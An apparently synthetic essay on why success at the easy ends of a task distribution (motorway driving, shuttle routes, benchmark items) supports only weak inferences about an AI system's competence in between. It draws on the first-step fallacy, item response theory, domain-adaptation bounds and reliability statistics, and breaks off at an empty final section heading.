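# Inferring general capability from success at the easy ends of a task distribution

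## The inference from the ends to the middle

People usually judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do in a field after seeing it attempt only a few of the tasks. If it handles two parts of the field well, they often infer that it can handle, or soon will handle, whatever lies between them.

Driving is a simple example. A car holds its lane on a motorway for hours with nobody touching the wheel, and a driverless shuttle carries passengers round a business park on a fixed route at walking pace. Someone who has ridden in both concludes that city driving is nearly solved, because machines can manage speed on the motorway and pedestrians and parked vans in the business park, and a city street looks like a blend of the two.

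The full range of driving situations, together with how often each comes up, is a *task distribution*. Motorway driving is a *bounded subdomain*, a part of the range whose conditions people have restricted, here by fencing off the road and banning pedestrians, bicycles and oncoming traffic. The shuttle's route is another. An *easy end* is a bounded subdomain at the edge of the range where a given system does well. The *middle* is everything between the easy ends, and it usually holds most of the ordinary work in the field. *Interpolation* is inferring success in the middle from success at the ends.

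The inference is weak in the driving example because each end is easy for a different reason. On the motorway, almost nothing crosses the car's path. The shuttle meets pedestrians, but at walking pace it can stop almost at once when its sensors detect something odd. A car turning across oncoming traffic in town, with a cyclist alongside and someone stepping off the kerb, has neither protection.

### What counts as "between"

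Whether one task lies between two others depends on how someone has ordered them. If we order the three kinds of driving by speed, city driving falls between the shuttle route and the motorway. If we order them by how many road users might cross the vehicle's path in the next minute, the motorway comes first, the quiet shuttle route second and city driving last. On the second ordering, anyone who infers success at city driving from success at the other two is extrapolating.

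The most familiar way to order tasks for AI systems is by length, usually measured as the time a person would need. Answering a factual question takes a minute. Reformatting a hundred thousand customer records would take a clerk months, but it repeats one small step. A week-long search for a fault in an unfamiliar program falls between them in length but resembles neither, because each step depends on the result of the last. Simply lengthening a task can also change its nature. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, quotes two specialists in pattern recognition who reported "a fairly big jump" from recognising isolated words to recognising continuous speech.

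Tasks also differ in how well specified they are and how easily anyone can check the result. A competition mathematics problem with a numerical answer is a *verifiable task*, because a program can mark it instantly. A request for a birthday poem is at the opposite end, so loosely specified that almost any fluent answer will do. *Judgement tasks*, such as advising a firm whether to settle a lawsuit, fall between the two. The advice can be badly wrong, but only an expert can tell. Checking it takes time, and a second expert may disagree.

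A tight specification can make a language task much easier, as Daniel Bobrow's 1960s program STUDENT shows. STUDENT solved algebra problems written in English. As Dreyfus describes it, the program cut sentences at cue words such as "times" and "equals", turned the pieces into equations, and tried another cut if the equations had no solution. Requiring soluble equations resolved some ambiguities that ordinary talk leaves open, but not all. Given the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies", the program multiplied "the number of" by "I went to the movies". Bobrow was careful to claim only that STUDENT handled a restricted subset of English, but Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in *Scientific American* that it "understands English".

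The remaining ordering is by how common a situation is. In medicine, colds are common, and a few rare diseases appear so often in textbooks and exams that any system trained on medical writing will have encountered them many times. Patients with two ordinary illnesses that mask each other's symptoms are rarer than patients with colds, and far less is written about them than about the famous rare diseases.

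These orderings do not agree. A five-minute call to calm an angry customer is short and common but hard to grade, so "it succeeds at both ends" means little until someone names the ordering.

### Easy for a machine, hard for people

Whether an end is easy depends on the system. Competition mathematics is too hard for most adults but is an easy end for the leading language models. The general pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his observation that it is fairly easy to get computers to adult level at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, because seeing and moving evolved over a very long time and deliberate reasoning over a much shorter one. People see and move so well that they no longer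 notice the effort.

Human abilities tend to go together. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and licenses them for every road in the country. This works tolerably well because people who can manage the test route can mostly manage the rest. Someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also book a train. Observers reason the same way about machines. When a machine succeeds at tasks that are hard for people, they assume it can also do everything people find easier, and that inference is much less safe than it feels.

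### "It can" and "it soon will"

Success at the ends can lead people to claim that the system can do the middle now (the static claim) or that it, or a successor, soon will (the forecast). A fair trial on tasks from the middle can settle the static claim today, but not the forecast. So when a static claim fails, people often replace it with a forecast, such as that a self-driving car that can't cope with a city junction this year will cope next year.

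The forecast assumes that whatever worked at the easy ends will keep working closer to the middle, or that something better will replace it in time. Minsky, though optimistic, saw the weakness of that premise in 1961, when he remarked that what had succeeded with easy problems "did not extend smoothly to the difficult ones." Dreyfus later used the remark against the field. A forecast can also miss its date and come partly true afterwards, as happened with driverless taxis.

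Forecasters rely on these inferences largely because the ends are easier to measure. Mathematics contests, for example, produce dated scores that can be plotted as a trend, while measuring the middle takes experts' time and yields slower, messier results. Forecasters also face some pressure to produce numbers. The commenter lukeprog, replying to Eevee🔹's Effective Altruism Forum post *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which linked to Mitchell's paper of the same name, complained that sceptics such as Mitchell offered only qualitative arguments. Without quantified predictions, lukeprog could not even tell whether the sceptics expected slower progress than the people with models did.

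That complaint is reasonable, because anyone who plans ahead has to forecast before the middle has been measured. Some inference from tested tasks to untested ones is unavoidable, and it is sound under the right formal conditions.

### The first-step fallacy

The classic objection to reasoning from early success comes from machine translation. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed the public a computer translating Russian into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins writes in a history of the demonstration that it made the front pages of the major American newspapers and raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

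Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, reckoned that he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in June 1952. By the end of 1958, he estimated that the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) explained that these researchers were confident because they had solved a large number of problems quickly. He wrote that these were "just the simplest ones", and that the "few" that remained were very hard. Researchers naturally take the easy problems first, so the number of problems they have solved will overstate their progress.

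Bar-Hillel came to call this mistake the fallacy of the first step. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he held that getting a machine from no performance to poor performance usually takes far less work than getting it from poor performance to correct performance. For a 1967 talk, he used the example of chess. If a computer plays the first six or seven moves well, nobody can deduce that it will play the rest of the game well.

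The day before the talk, Seymour Papert of MIT announced that his colleague Richard Greenblatt had written a program that played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly conceded that he had been wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program. It made good textbook moves, each within a second or so, until at the tenth move he deliberately chose one that no expert would have recommended. The program ran for about a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was sure to win. His example had ordered positions by how far into the game they came, but it was an uncommon position that exposed the program's weakness.

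Dreyfus took up the idea and found the same pattern in translation, problem solving and pattern recognition, where dramatic success with simple tasks gave way to diminishing returns. In 1972 he left two explanations open. Progress might resemble acceleration towards the speed of light, where further gains are possible but each takes more energy than the last, or it might resemble climbing a tree to reach the moon, where an entirely different technique is needed. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) adds the "micro-worlds" of the 1960s and early 1970s, artificial settings in which programmers fixed in advance the few features that could matter. Researchers assumed that the techniques would generalise to everyday common sense, but by Dreyfus's account there were no successful follow-ups.

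Dreyfus makes the logical point most plainly in his last treatment of it, *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He argues that first-step thinking assumes a successful last step, but climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. Mitchell lists the same error first among her four fallacies, describing it as the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which people had hailed as a step towards general intelligence. Following Dreyfus, she argues that the obstacle on this supposed continuum has always been common sense.

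This seems right as a point of logic, but it served its inventors poorly as a guide to what machines would never do. Bar-Hillel believed he had "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, and not only in the near future. Sixty years later, Mitchell listed translation among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for similar confidence, picking out his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. The claim that later success will not come needs evidence beyond the fact that early success doesn't prove it will.

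Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI risk, replied more specifically to Mitchell in Eevee🔹's thread. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with near-infinite data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he said it seemed misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning, in which a user puts a handful of worked examples into the model's input and the model takes up the task with no further training. Deep Blue only played chess, so its victories were evidence about little else. A model that picks up many unrelated tasks from a few examples each gives evidence from many parts of the task distribution. Ngo's argument is the stronger one, and the general-purpose models of 2026 descend from the same line of work as GPT-3. He also drew the opposite lesson from Moravec's paradox, that if chess and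 Go proved easy for machines, mathematics and physics might too.

A forum essay, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, accepts that the fallacy is real but objects that narrow successes do transfer a little. Its example is DeepMind's quick move from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which also mastered some Atari video games. The method carried over, but AlphaGo itself never learned to play Atari, so the example supports a forecast about successors and not a claim about what an existing system can do. The essay also guesses that GPT-3 had 1% of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001%, which would put GPT-3 closer to the goal than to chess in orders of magnitude. The comparison depends on the continuum that Dreyfus doubted.

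### One success or two

The first-step fallacy is to extrapolate from a single success to a goal beyond anything yet tested, and the dispute is over whether further progress would reach that goal. Interpolation looks much more respectable because it has a success on either side of its target. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can estimate it at one o'clock with some confidence.

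The estimate works because temperature usually changes smoothly over an hour or two. Tasks may not vary smoothly, and those in the middle may have a feature that those at both ends lack. Ngo's reply doesn't resolve this problem. Few-shot learning is a reason to think that a system's abilities are broad, but a system with broad abilities could still fail at a good deal of ordinary work, even if it were a real step towards general intelligence.

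A chess program could play its first ten moves from a stored book of openings, and its last moves, when only a few pieces remain, from a table that lists the best move in every such position. It would play both ends of the game extremely well. In the long middle, neither the book nor the table would contain the position on the board, so the program would have no basis for choosing a move. With a good search routine, it might play the middle well too, but its record at the two ends would not be the reason to expect that.

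## When the inference is valid

Written out in full, the claim that a system can already do the middle has three premises:

1. The system masters both ends, A and B.
2. The middle lies between A and B in the respects that matter to the system.
3. Difficulty changes slowly between A and B, and the skills the system has at each end combine without loss.

So the system can do the middle. (The forecast that it soon will needs a further premise about the pace of progress.)

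People who argue this way usually offer evidence for the first premise and assume the other two. That does no harm when the middle is a mixture of the ends, so that every task in it is an ordinary A task or an ordinary B task. A system that gets 1% of each wrong will get 1% of the mixture wrong, whatever the proportions. An office job of sorting invoices in the morning and transcribing recordings in the afternoon is a mixture of this kind. City driving is not a mixture of its ends, because its hardest moments occur at neither one.

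### Does the score measure the skill?

A system can score well at an easy end of a task distribution without having the skill the test is named for. Mitchell points to shortcut learning, in which a system picks up statistical associations that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Two versions of a small language model, Mistral 7B, answered 250 multiple-choice questions about which edit to a name was the funny one. They scored 109 and 113, but one version did about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C. Across four benchmarks, questions grouped more strongly by correct answer when the researchers scored the option's letter than when they scored its text. Such scores therefore probably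 reflect, at least partly, a bias towards certain letters, which has nothing to do with humour.

Anyone can check this premise by writing new questions, shuffling the answer options and scoring the text of each answer instead of its letter. If the result persists, the premise holds. This premise is the easiest of the three to fix, because doing so only requires more tasks of a kind already tested.

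### Similar to a person, similar to a machine

The second premise is unreliable because people judge what lies between A and B by how the tasks look to people. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe a hypothetical model that answers every question in arithmetic and multivariable calculus but none in single-variable calculus. No student has that profile, because multivariable calculus builds on single-variable calculus. Users who see the model succeed at both ends may give it all three kinds of question, and if there are equal numbers of each, it gets a third of them wrong. A weaker model that knows only arithmetic might get nothing wrong, because its users would give it only arithmetic.

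Vafa and colleagues also ran a survey on how people generalise. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and revised their estimate. In one case the model, Llama-2 70B, had correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match. Respondents who saw this grew more confident that it would correctly answer a second, almost identically worded question, but it got the second question wrong.

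Llama-2 is an old model, but people have made the same complaint about its successors. *A Bear Case*, a forum essay of March 2025, says that models in general do well at one task and badly at a very similar one, even where any human who can do the first can do the second. It describes a model's competence as a set of isolated points in the space of problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. The points are the problems whose solutions were in the training data. If that is right, success at two points is not evidence that the model can solve the problems between them.

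Some of the essay's forecasts have held up poorly. One was that longer written reasoning would not solve mathematics, with the caveat that solving it might invalidate the essay's other predictions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis among recent gains. Islands of memorised solutions are a poor description of a system that helps with such work. But the observation about near-identical tasks doesn't depend on the forecasts, and the exam is a good test of it.

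The exam has 136 families of four questions. Questions in a family require the same elementary skill and logic but differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues gave every question six times to each of 18 models. Models that failed one question mostly didn't fail the rest of its family, as they should have done if they had simply lacked the skill. On a scale where 0 means that failures within a family are unrelated and 1 means that a model fails either all of a family or none of it, the twelve best models scored between 0.09 and 0.20.

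Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants had 11 failures in 324 attempts combined. So something made that variant hard for models in general, although the researchers had checked by hand that its logic matched the others'. Tasks do seem to have an order of difficulty for models, but people can't see it by inspecting the tasks.

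People's sense of difficulty is no better a guide. Mitchell quotes Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer, suggesting in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question and found a rank correlation of −0.64, meaning that models tended to do worse where people did better. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest areas.

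A defender of the second premise can point out that the exam shows such gaps exist but not how common they are, because it includes only variants that at least one model in a trial panel failed. People were given only the original question in each family of four, so nobody has measured whether a person who can answer one can answer them all. The best models also answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while individual human raters got 91% of the originals. So when a task looks the same to a person as one a leading model has just done, the model will usually succeed. That is a decent rule of thumb for very similar tasks, but the middle of a task distribution is usually much further from the ends than a reworded question is from the original.

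Another defence is to let the models' own results determine which tasks are close together. The method that Luo and colleagues used places models and questions on a map so that, after allowing for the model's overall ability and the question's difficulty, a model does better on the questions nearest to it. They mapped 1,348 models and 5,761 questions. One task, about following directions, split into two clumps, one made up of questions with the answer "No" and the other of questions with the answer "Yes". A person might have sorted them by the length of the route or the number of turns. A map like this can give "between" a meaning for models, but drawing it requires results from the same tasks that the argument was meant to let people skip testing.

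### Between, in geometry

Machine-learning research has an exact definition of interpolation, in which each example is a point whose coordinates are its features, such as the brightness of each pixel. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

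Most new points fall inside the convex hull of the training examples when there is only one feature, but almost none do when there are many. Suppose a thousand training examples have a thousand unrelated features each. For any one feature, the chance that a new example falls outside the training range is 2 in 1,001. The chance that it does so on at least one of the thousand features is 86%, and falling outside the range on a single feature puts it outside the hull.

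Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. New points stay inside the convex hull of the examples only if the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion for a hundred dimensions. When they used ten internal features of a trained image-recognition network, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With thirty features, only 1% did. Yet such networks recognise new images very well, so they conclude that being inside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will succeed.

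In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the first half of this. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions it uses, and most test points lay inside the hull in that smaller space. But he agrees that hull membership doesn't seem to be what matters.

Given this result, nobody can support the second premise by saying that the middle is literally inside the region the ends mark out, since in a space with many features it almost certainly isn't. Saying that the middle is outside the training data doesn't refute the premise either, because that is equally true of countless images that networks classify correctly. The result also doesn't show how well a system handles a new kind of task, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images, whereas city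 streets and motorways come from different distributions.

### A hump of difficulty

For the third premise, the natural tool is *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. In its simplest form it gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty:

probability of success = logistic(ability − difficulty), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

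The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and its inverse turns a probability into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 99% chance about 4.6. So in this model, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty.

If the model is right, a system that succeeds 99% of the time at a task will succeed at least that often at every easier task. Anyone who knows the order of difficulty can therefore test a system on a task harder than the middle of the distribution and infer that it will do at least as well on the middle, which is roughly how school exams work.

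Success at two easy ends does not justify an inference about the tasks between them. If a system has an ability of 4.6 and the tasks at both ends have a difficulty of 0, it will succeed at each end 99% of the time. If the tasks in the middle have a difficulty of 7, it will succeed at them about 8% of the time. This is consistent with the formula, which has no term for where a task sits between two others.

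The safe inference, from hard questions to easier ones, also has conditions. The questions must be ranked by how hard they are for the machine, and a person who reasons from olympiad mathematics down to counting mugs is ranking them by how hard they are for humans. The chance of success must also rise equally steeply with ability on every question. A common extension of the model allows this steepness to vary by multiplying the gap between ability and difficulty by a slope for each question. A system with an ability of 4 would then succeed 98% of the time on a question with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, but only 88% of the time on an easier question with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 0.5. Badly worded questions can have low slopes because greater ability doesn't help much with them.

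The larger worry is that a single number may not capture ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of the theory that replaces this number with a list of abilities. In that version, tasks in the middle may require an ability that neither end tested, such as predicting what a pedestrian will do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real scores fit a single scale fairly well, but even a perfect fit would not rule out the hump.

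### How smooth is smooth enough?

A defender of the third premise can reply that difficulty changes gradually, and that a peak in difficulty between the easy ends, if high enough to matter, would need a steep rise and fall on either side. This reply is sensible, and we can work out how strongly it supports the premise.

If a system succeeds 99% of the time at both easy ends, A and B, its log-odds of success there are about 4.6. If A and B are one unit apart and the log-odds change by at most L per unit of distance, the log-odds at the midpoint are at least about 4.6 − L/2.

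| L | Lowest possible log-odds at the midpoint | Guaranteed success at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 10 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 20 | −5.4 | under 1% |

These are worst cases. With L at 10, the system may still do very well at the midpoint, but its results at the ends no longer guarantee that. A guarantee of even 90% there requires L to be below about 4.8. Raising success at the ends to 99.9%, which has log-odds of 6.9, raises the guarantee for L = 10 from 40% to 87%. If the system instead scores 99% at the midpoint as well as the ends, no task on the line is more than a quarter of a unit from a tested one, and the guarantee for L = 10 becomes 89% everywhere. Testing between the ends works well only when tasks vary in one way. If they vary in ten ways and each needs five settings, covering every combination takes nearly ten million tests.

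The missing premise is a value for L, which people who argue from the ends rarely supply. *Humanity's First Exam* allows a rough guess. In the spatial reasoning family, the 18 models taken together succeeded 97% of the time on three of the questions and 28% on the fourth, a fall of 4.3 in log-odds. If rewording a question counts as a tenth of the distance from A to B, L is at least 43 on that stretch, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

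The researchers picked out that case because it is striking, but L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere on the line. Someone who claims only that the system can do *most* of the middle can use a typical slope instead. The exam results support that claim better. Among the twelve best models, in most families with any failure, the model had trouble with just one question and solved the other three on all six attempts. But "most of the middle" is a weaker conclusion than people usually want, and it doesn't identify which tasks to keep away from the system.

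Under the third premise, skills also combine without loss. Even if they do, errors accumulate across steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred-step task 37% of the time. Combining skills may introduce further errors.

Smoothness and distance don't matter in one case, when someone can easily translate every task in the middle into a task at one of the ends. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* compares chess to an NP-complete problem, one into which every problem in a large class can be translated, so that a fast solution to it would solve them all. Mastery of the ends carries over to the middle in the same way, provided someone does the translating. For example, a model that reliably writes short programs can multiply enormous numbers by writing a program to do it.

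### Rules that agree at the ends

Learning theory has a more general result about systems that learn in one setting and then work in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, such as a spam filter that learns from existing users' mail and then sorts a new user's. They call the first setting the source and the second the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that

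target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules the classifier could have learnt, between how often the two rules disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. It can be as high as 2, at which point the bound allows an error of 100% and is useless. Unlabelled examples from both settings are enough to estimate it. The other term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve over both settings. If no rule does well in both, λ is large and there is little point in learning from the source alone.

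Here the source is the two ends of the task distribution and the target is the middle. If the error at the ends is 1%, half the divergence between the ends and the middle is 5%, and λ is 2%, then the error in the middle is at most 8%, which would justify the inference.

Driving shows how the inference can fail. Suppose a car could learn either to brake for any pedestrian within three metres, or to brake for any pedestrian within its stopping distance plus a margin. At walking pace the two rules produce nearly the same behaviour, and on a motorway they never differ because there are no pedestrians. Practice at these two ends therefore can't teach the car which rule is right, yet at 50 kilometres an hour in town the three-metre rule is lethal. The rules diverge so much in this middle range because it combines speed with pedestrians, which neither end does.

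λ may be less of a worry. People drive on motorways, in business parks and in towns, so something close to one good rule for all of them exists, though it doesn't follow that a given system could learn it.

The bound does not depend on whether the target lies between the sources. Divergence can be low for a target far outside them and high for one halfway between them. The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so a large divergence doesn't show that the system will fail. Ben-David and colleagues point out that an absolute guarantee would require strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, and people who reason from the ends haven't stated those assumptions.

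### How much the ends should change anyone's mind

Most people who cite success at the easy ends would say they mean it as evidence of general capability, not a guarantee. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how often a system that can't do the tasks in the middle would still master those at the ends.

Suppose that, before seeing any results, an observer thinks that 30% of systems can do the tasks in the middle of the distribution, that all of these would pass at the easy ends, and that 80% of the others would too. Out of 1,000 systems, the 300 that can do the middle would pass at the ends, and so would 560 of the 700 that can't. Only 300 of the 860 that pass can do the middle, so seeing a system pass raises the observer's estimate that it can do the middle only from 30% to about 35%.

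If only 5% of incapable systems would master the ends, the same success raises the probability that the system is capable from 30% to 90%. Reaching 90% through easier successes would take fourteen independent ones, if 80% of incapable systems would manage each. Successes that are easy for the same reason aren't independent, so they count for less. Few-shot learning covers many unrelated tasks, which is why Ngo's point about it is persuasive. A single success in the middle that only 10% of incapable systems would achieve is stronger evidence than several easy ones, and raises the probability from 30% to 81%.

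On these assumptions, failures should weigh more than successes, because a system that fails at an end can't be one of the 300. People seem to weigh them this way. Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict whether their respondents would change their minds, and it put the chance at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This is sensible for human test-takers, but models that help to prove theorems still miscount objects in photographs, so a silly mistake is weaker evidence of general incompetence in a machine than in a person.

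The strength of the inference also depends on who chose the ends and when. People often pick the ends because of the successes they then cite as evidence. Suppose a field has twenty parts, and an incapable system has a 20% chance of mastering each. It will master at least two of them 93% of the time. If a developer tries all twenty and reports two successes, an observer's confidence that the system is capable should rise only from 30% to about 31%. If the observer had named the two parts beforehand, an incapable system would have mastered both only 4% of the time, and the same two successes would raise the observer's confidence to 91%.

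## Rare cases, repeated trials and what counts as mastery

The first premise of the argument from the ends is that the system has mastered them. More testing can check this, but the amount needed depends on how low the system's failure rate must be. Some tasks require more testing than anyone can do before putting the system to use.

### What an error costs

Suppose a writer asks a language model for a first draft of an essay. A good draft saves an hour, and a bad one wastes the five minutes it takes to read. If the model succeeds with probability p, asking is worthwhile when 60p > 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 8%.

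Suppose each mile in a self-driving car is worth a dollar to the passenger, and a fatal crash costs ten million dollars. By the same reasoning, the car is worth having only if it kills someone less than once in ten million miles. The public will probably want a much lower death rate, since human drivers in the United States cause about one death every 92 million miles.

The essay threshold is so low because the writer reads the draft and throws it away if it is bad. If the writer misses an invented quotation and cleaning up after publication takes a hundred hours, the break-even success rate rises to 99%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a similar distinction for *agents*, language models that run in a loop with tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review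 the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but nobody should leave it to issue refunds unattended. As an extreme case, they cite American aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

So "the system has mastered motorway driving" is incomplete without a failure rate, and the rate has to come from the cost of failing.

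### The rule of three

A run of successes with no failures puts a limit on how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If a system fails with probability f on each trial, independently of the others, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

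(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. For small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a hundred trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3%, and after a thousand it is probably below 0.3%. For very short runs, the approximation is a little too high and the exact formula is better. Six correct answers in a row, which is the most that Kelly and colleagues could observe for any model on any one question, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

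The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In it, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The required distance is three divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

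That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If one person dies, the distance needed for the same conclusion rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet.

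Less serious accidents are far more common, so measuring their rate takes far less driving. About 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million would be enough for reported crashes. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes. Minor crashes may be a poor guide to the death rate, however, because the ratio of deaths to minor crashes comes from human drivers, who sometimes speed or drive drunk. A self-driving car that rarely has minor crashes could still have an unusual and deadly fault.

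The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini defends the RAND report on these terms, as quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list. He says the result holds if accident-free distance is the only evidence of safety, and if the system, its environment and the pattern of driving stay the same. But developers keep changing the software. If they release a new version every three months, the 100-car fleet drives each version only about 5.5 million miles. Driving that far without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 55 per 100 million miles, fifty times the human rate. Developers can reasonably reply that most updates improve the car, but the old version's mileage can't show that.

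Motorway miles don't count as trials of city driving. Pooling the two assumes the similarity that the argument from the easy ends is supposed to establish.

Kalra and Paddock conclude only that developers can't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone, not that driverless cars are dangerous. They recommend adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot schemes. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the cars are on the road. Deploying them early might also help them improve faster, at the risk of a public backlash after a bad crash. Commercial fleets have since driven much farther than the test cars of 2016, so the evidence for the busiest fleets now comes mostly from real service.

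### Cases nobody has met yet

The rule of three assumes that every mile has the same independent chance of failure, and it doesn't account for what causes failures. Engineers usually find the causes and fix them, which may reduce the failure rate quickly, depending on how the failures are distributed.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on a taxi service's routes, such as a sofa in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each kind occurs on one trip in a million, so together they affect 1% of trips. Suppose also that the car fails at every kind it has not met before, and that engineers fix each failure perfectly the first time it occurs.

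After 100,000 trips, the cars have had about 1,000 unusual events, and the engineers have fixed about 950 kinds. More than 9,000 kinds remain, so the failure rate has fallen only from 1% to 0.9%. After a million trips, it is still 0.37%. The many kinds of case that are each rare but together common enough to matter are called the *long tail*.

In real tails, some kinds of rare case are much rarer than others, which makes late progress even slower. If a further million kinds each occur once in 100 million trips, they also affect 1% of trips in total, and a million trips of testing would leave 99% of that risk in place. The more common kinds stop causing failures early, so the failure rate falls quickly at first, and anyone who extends that trend will expect mastery too soon.

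The example is harsh in one respect, because a system can handle a case it has never met. A car that stops for any large object in its lane will stop for a sofa or a horse, and a good general rule may cover thousands of kinds of case. The arithmetic gives only how often new cases will turn up, and the failure rate also depends on how well the system handles them.

Testers can estimate the chance that the next case will be of a kind they have never seen, even without knowing how many kinds exist. They divide the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of cases so far. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

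The number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases N, estimates the total probability of the kinds not yet seen. In N cases, a rare kind with probability p fails to appear with probability about e^(−Np), and appears exactly once with probability about Np × e^(−Np). The expected number of kinds seen once, divided by N, is therefore the sum of p × e^(−Np) over all kinds, which is also the expected total probability of the unseen kinds. In the taxi example, about 905 kinds will have occurred exactly once after 100,000 trips. Dividing gives 0.9%, which is the correct probability, and the testers can calculate it from their log alone.

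The estimate's weakness is that it is only as good as the testers' classification of cases into kinds. If they count every street scene as its own kind, every kind has occurred exactly once and the estimate is 100%. If they sort everything into "obstacle" and "no obstacle", the estimate falls to zero within a day. People's judgments of which cases are alike also often don't match how the machine treats them.

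Rarity hampers training as well as testing. In a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng called this problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous moments are so uncommon in driving that almost all the data a car gathers contain little or no information about them. If one moment in a million is dangerous, a random batch of a thousand moments has a 0.1% chance of including one, so a learning system spends nearly all its training on moments from which it can't learn to avoid a crash. Developers can compensate by simulating many dangerous moments, but this helps much less with kinds of danger that nobody thought to include in the simulator.

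### Long chains of steps

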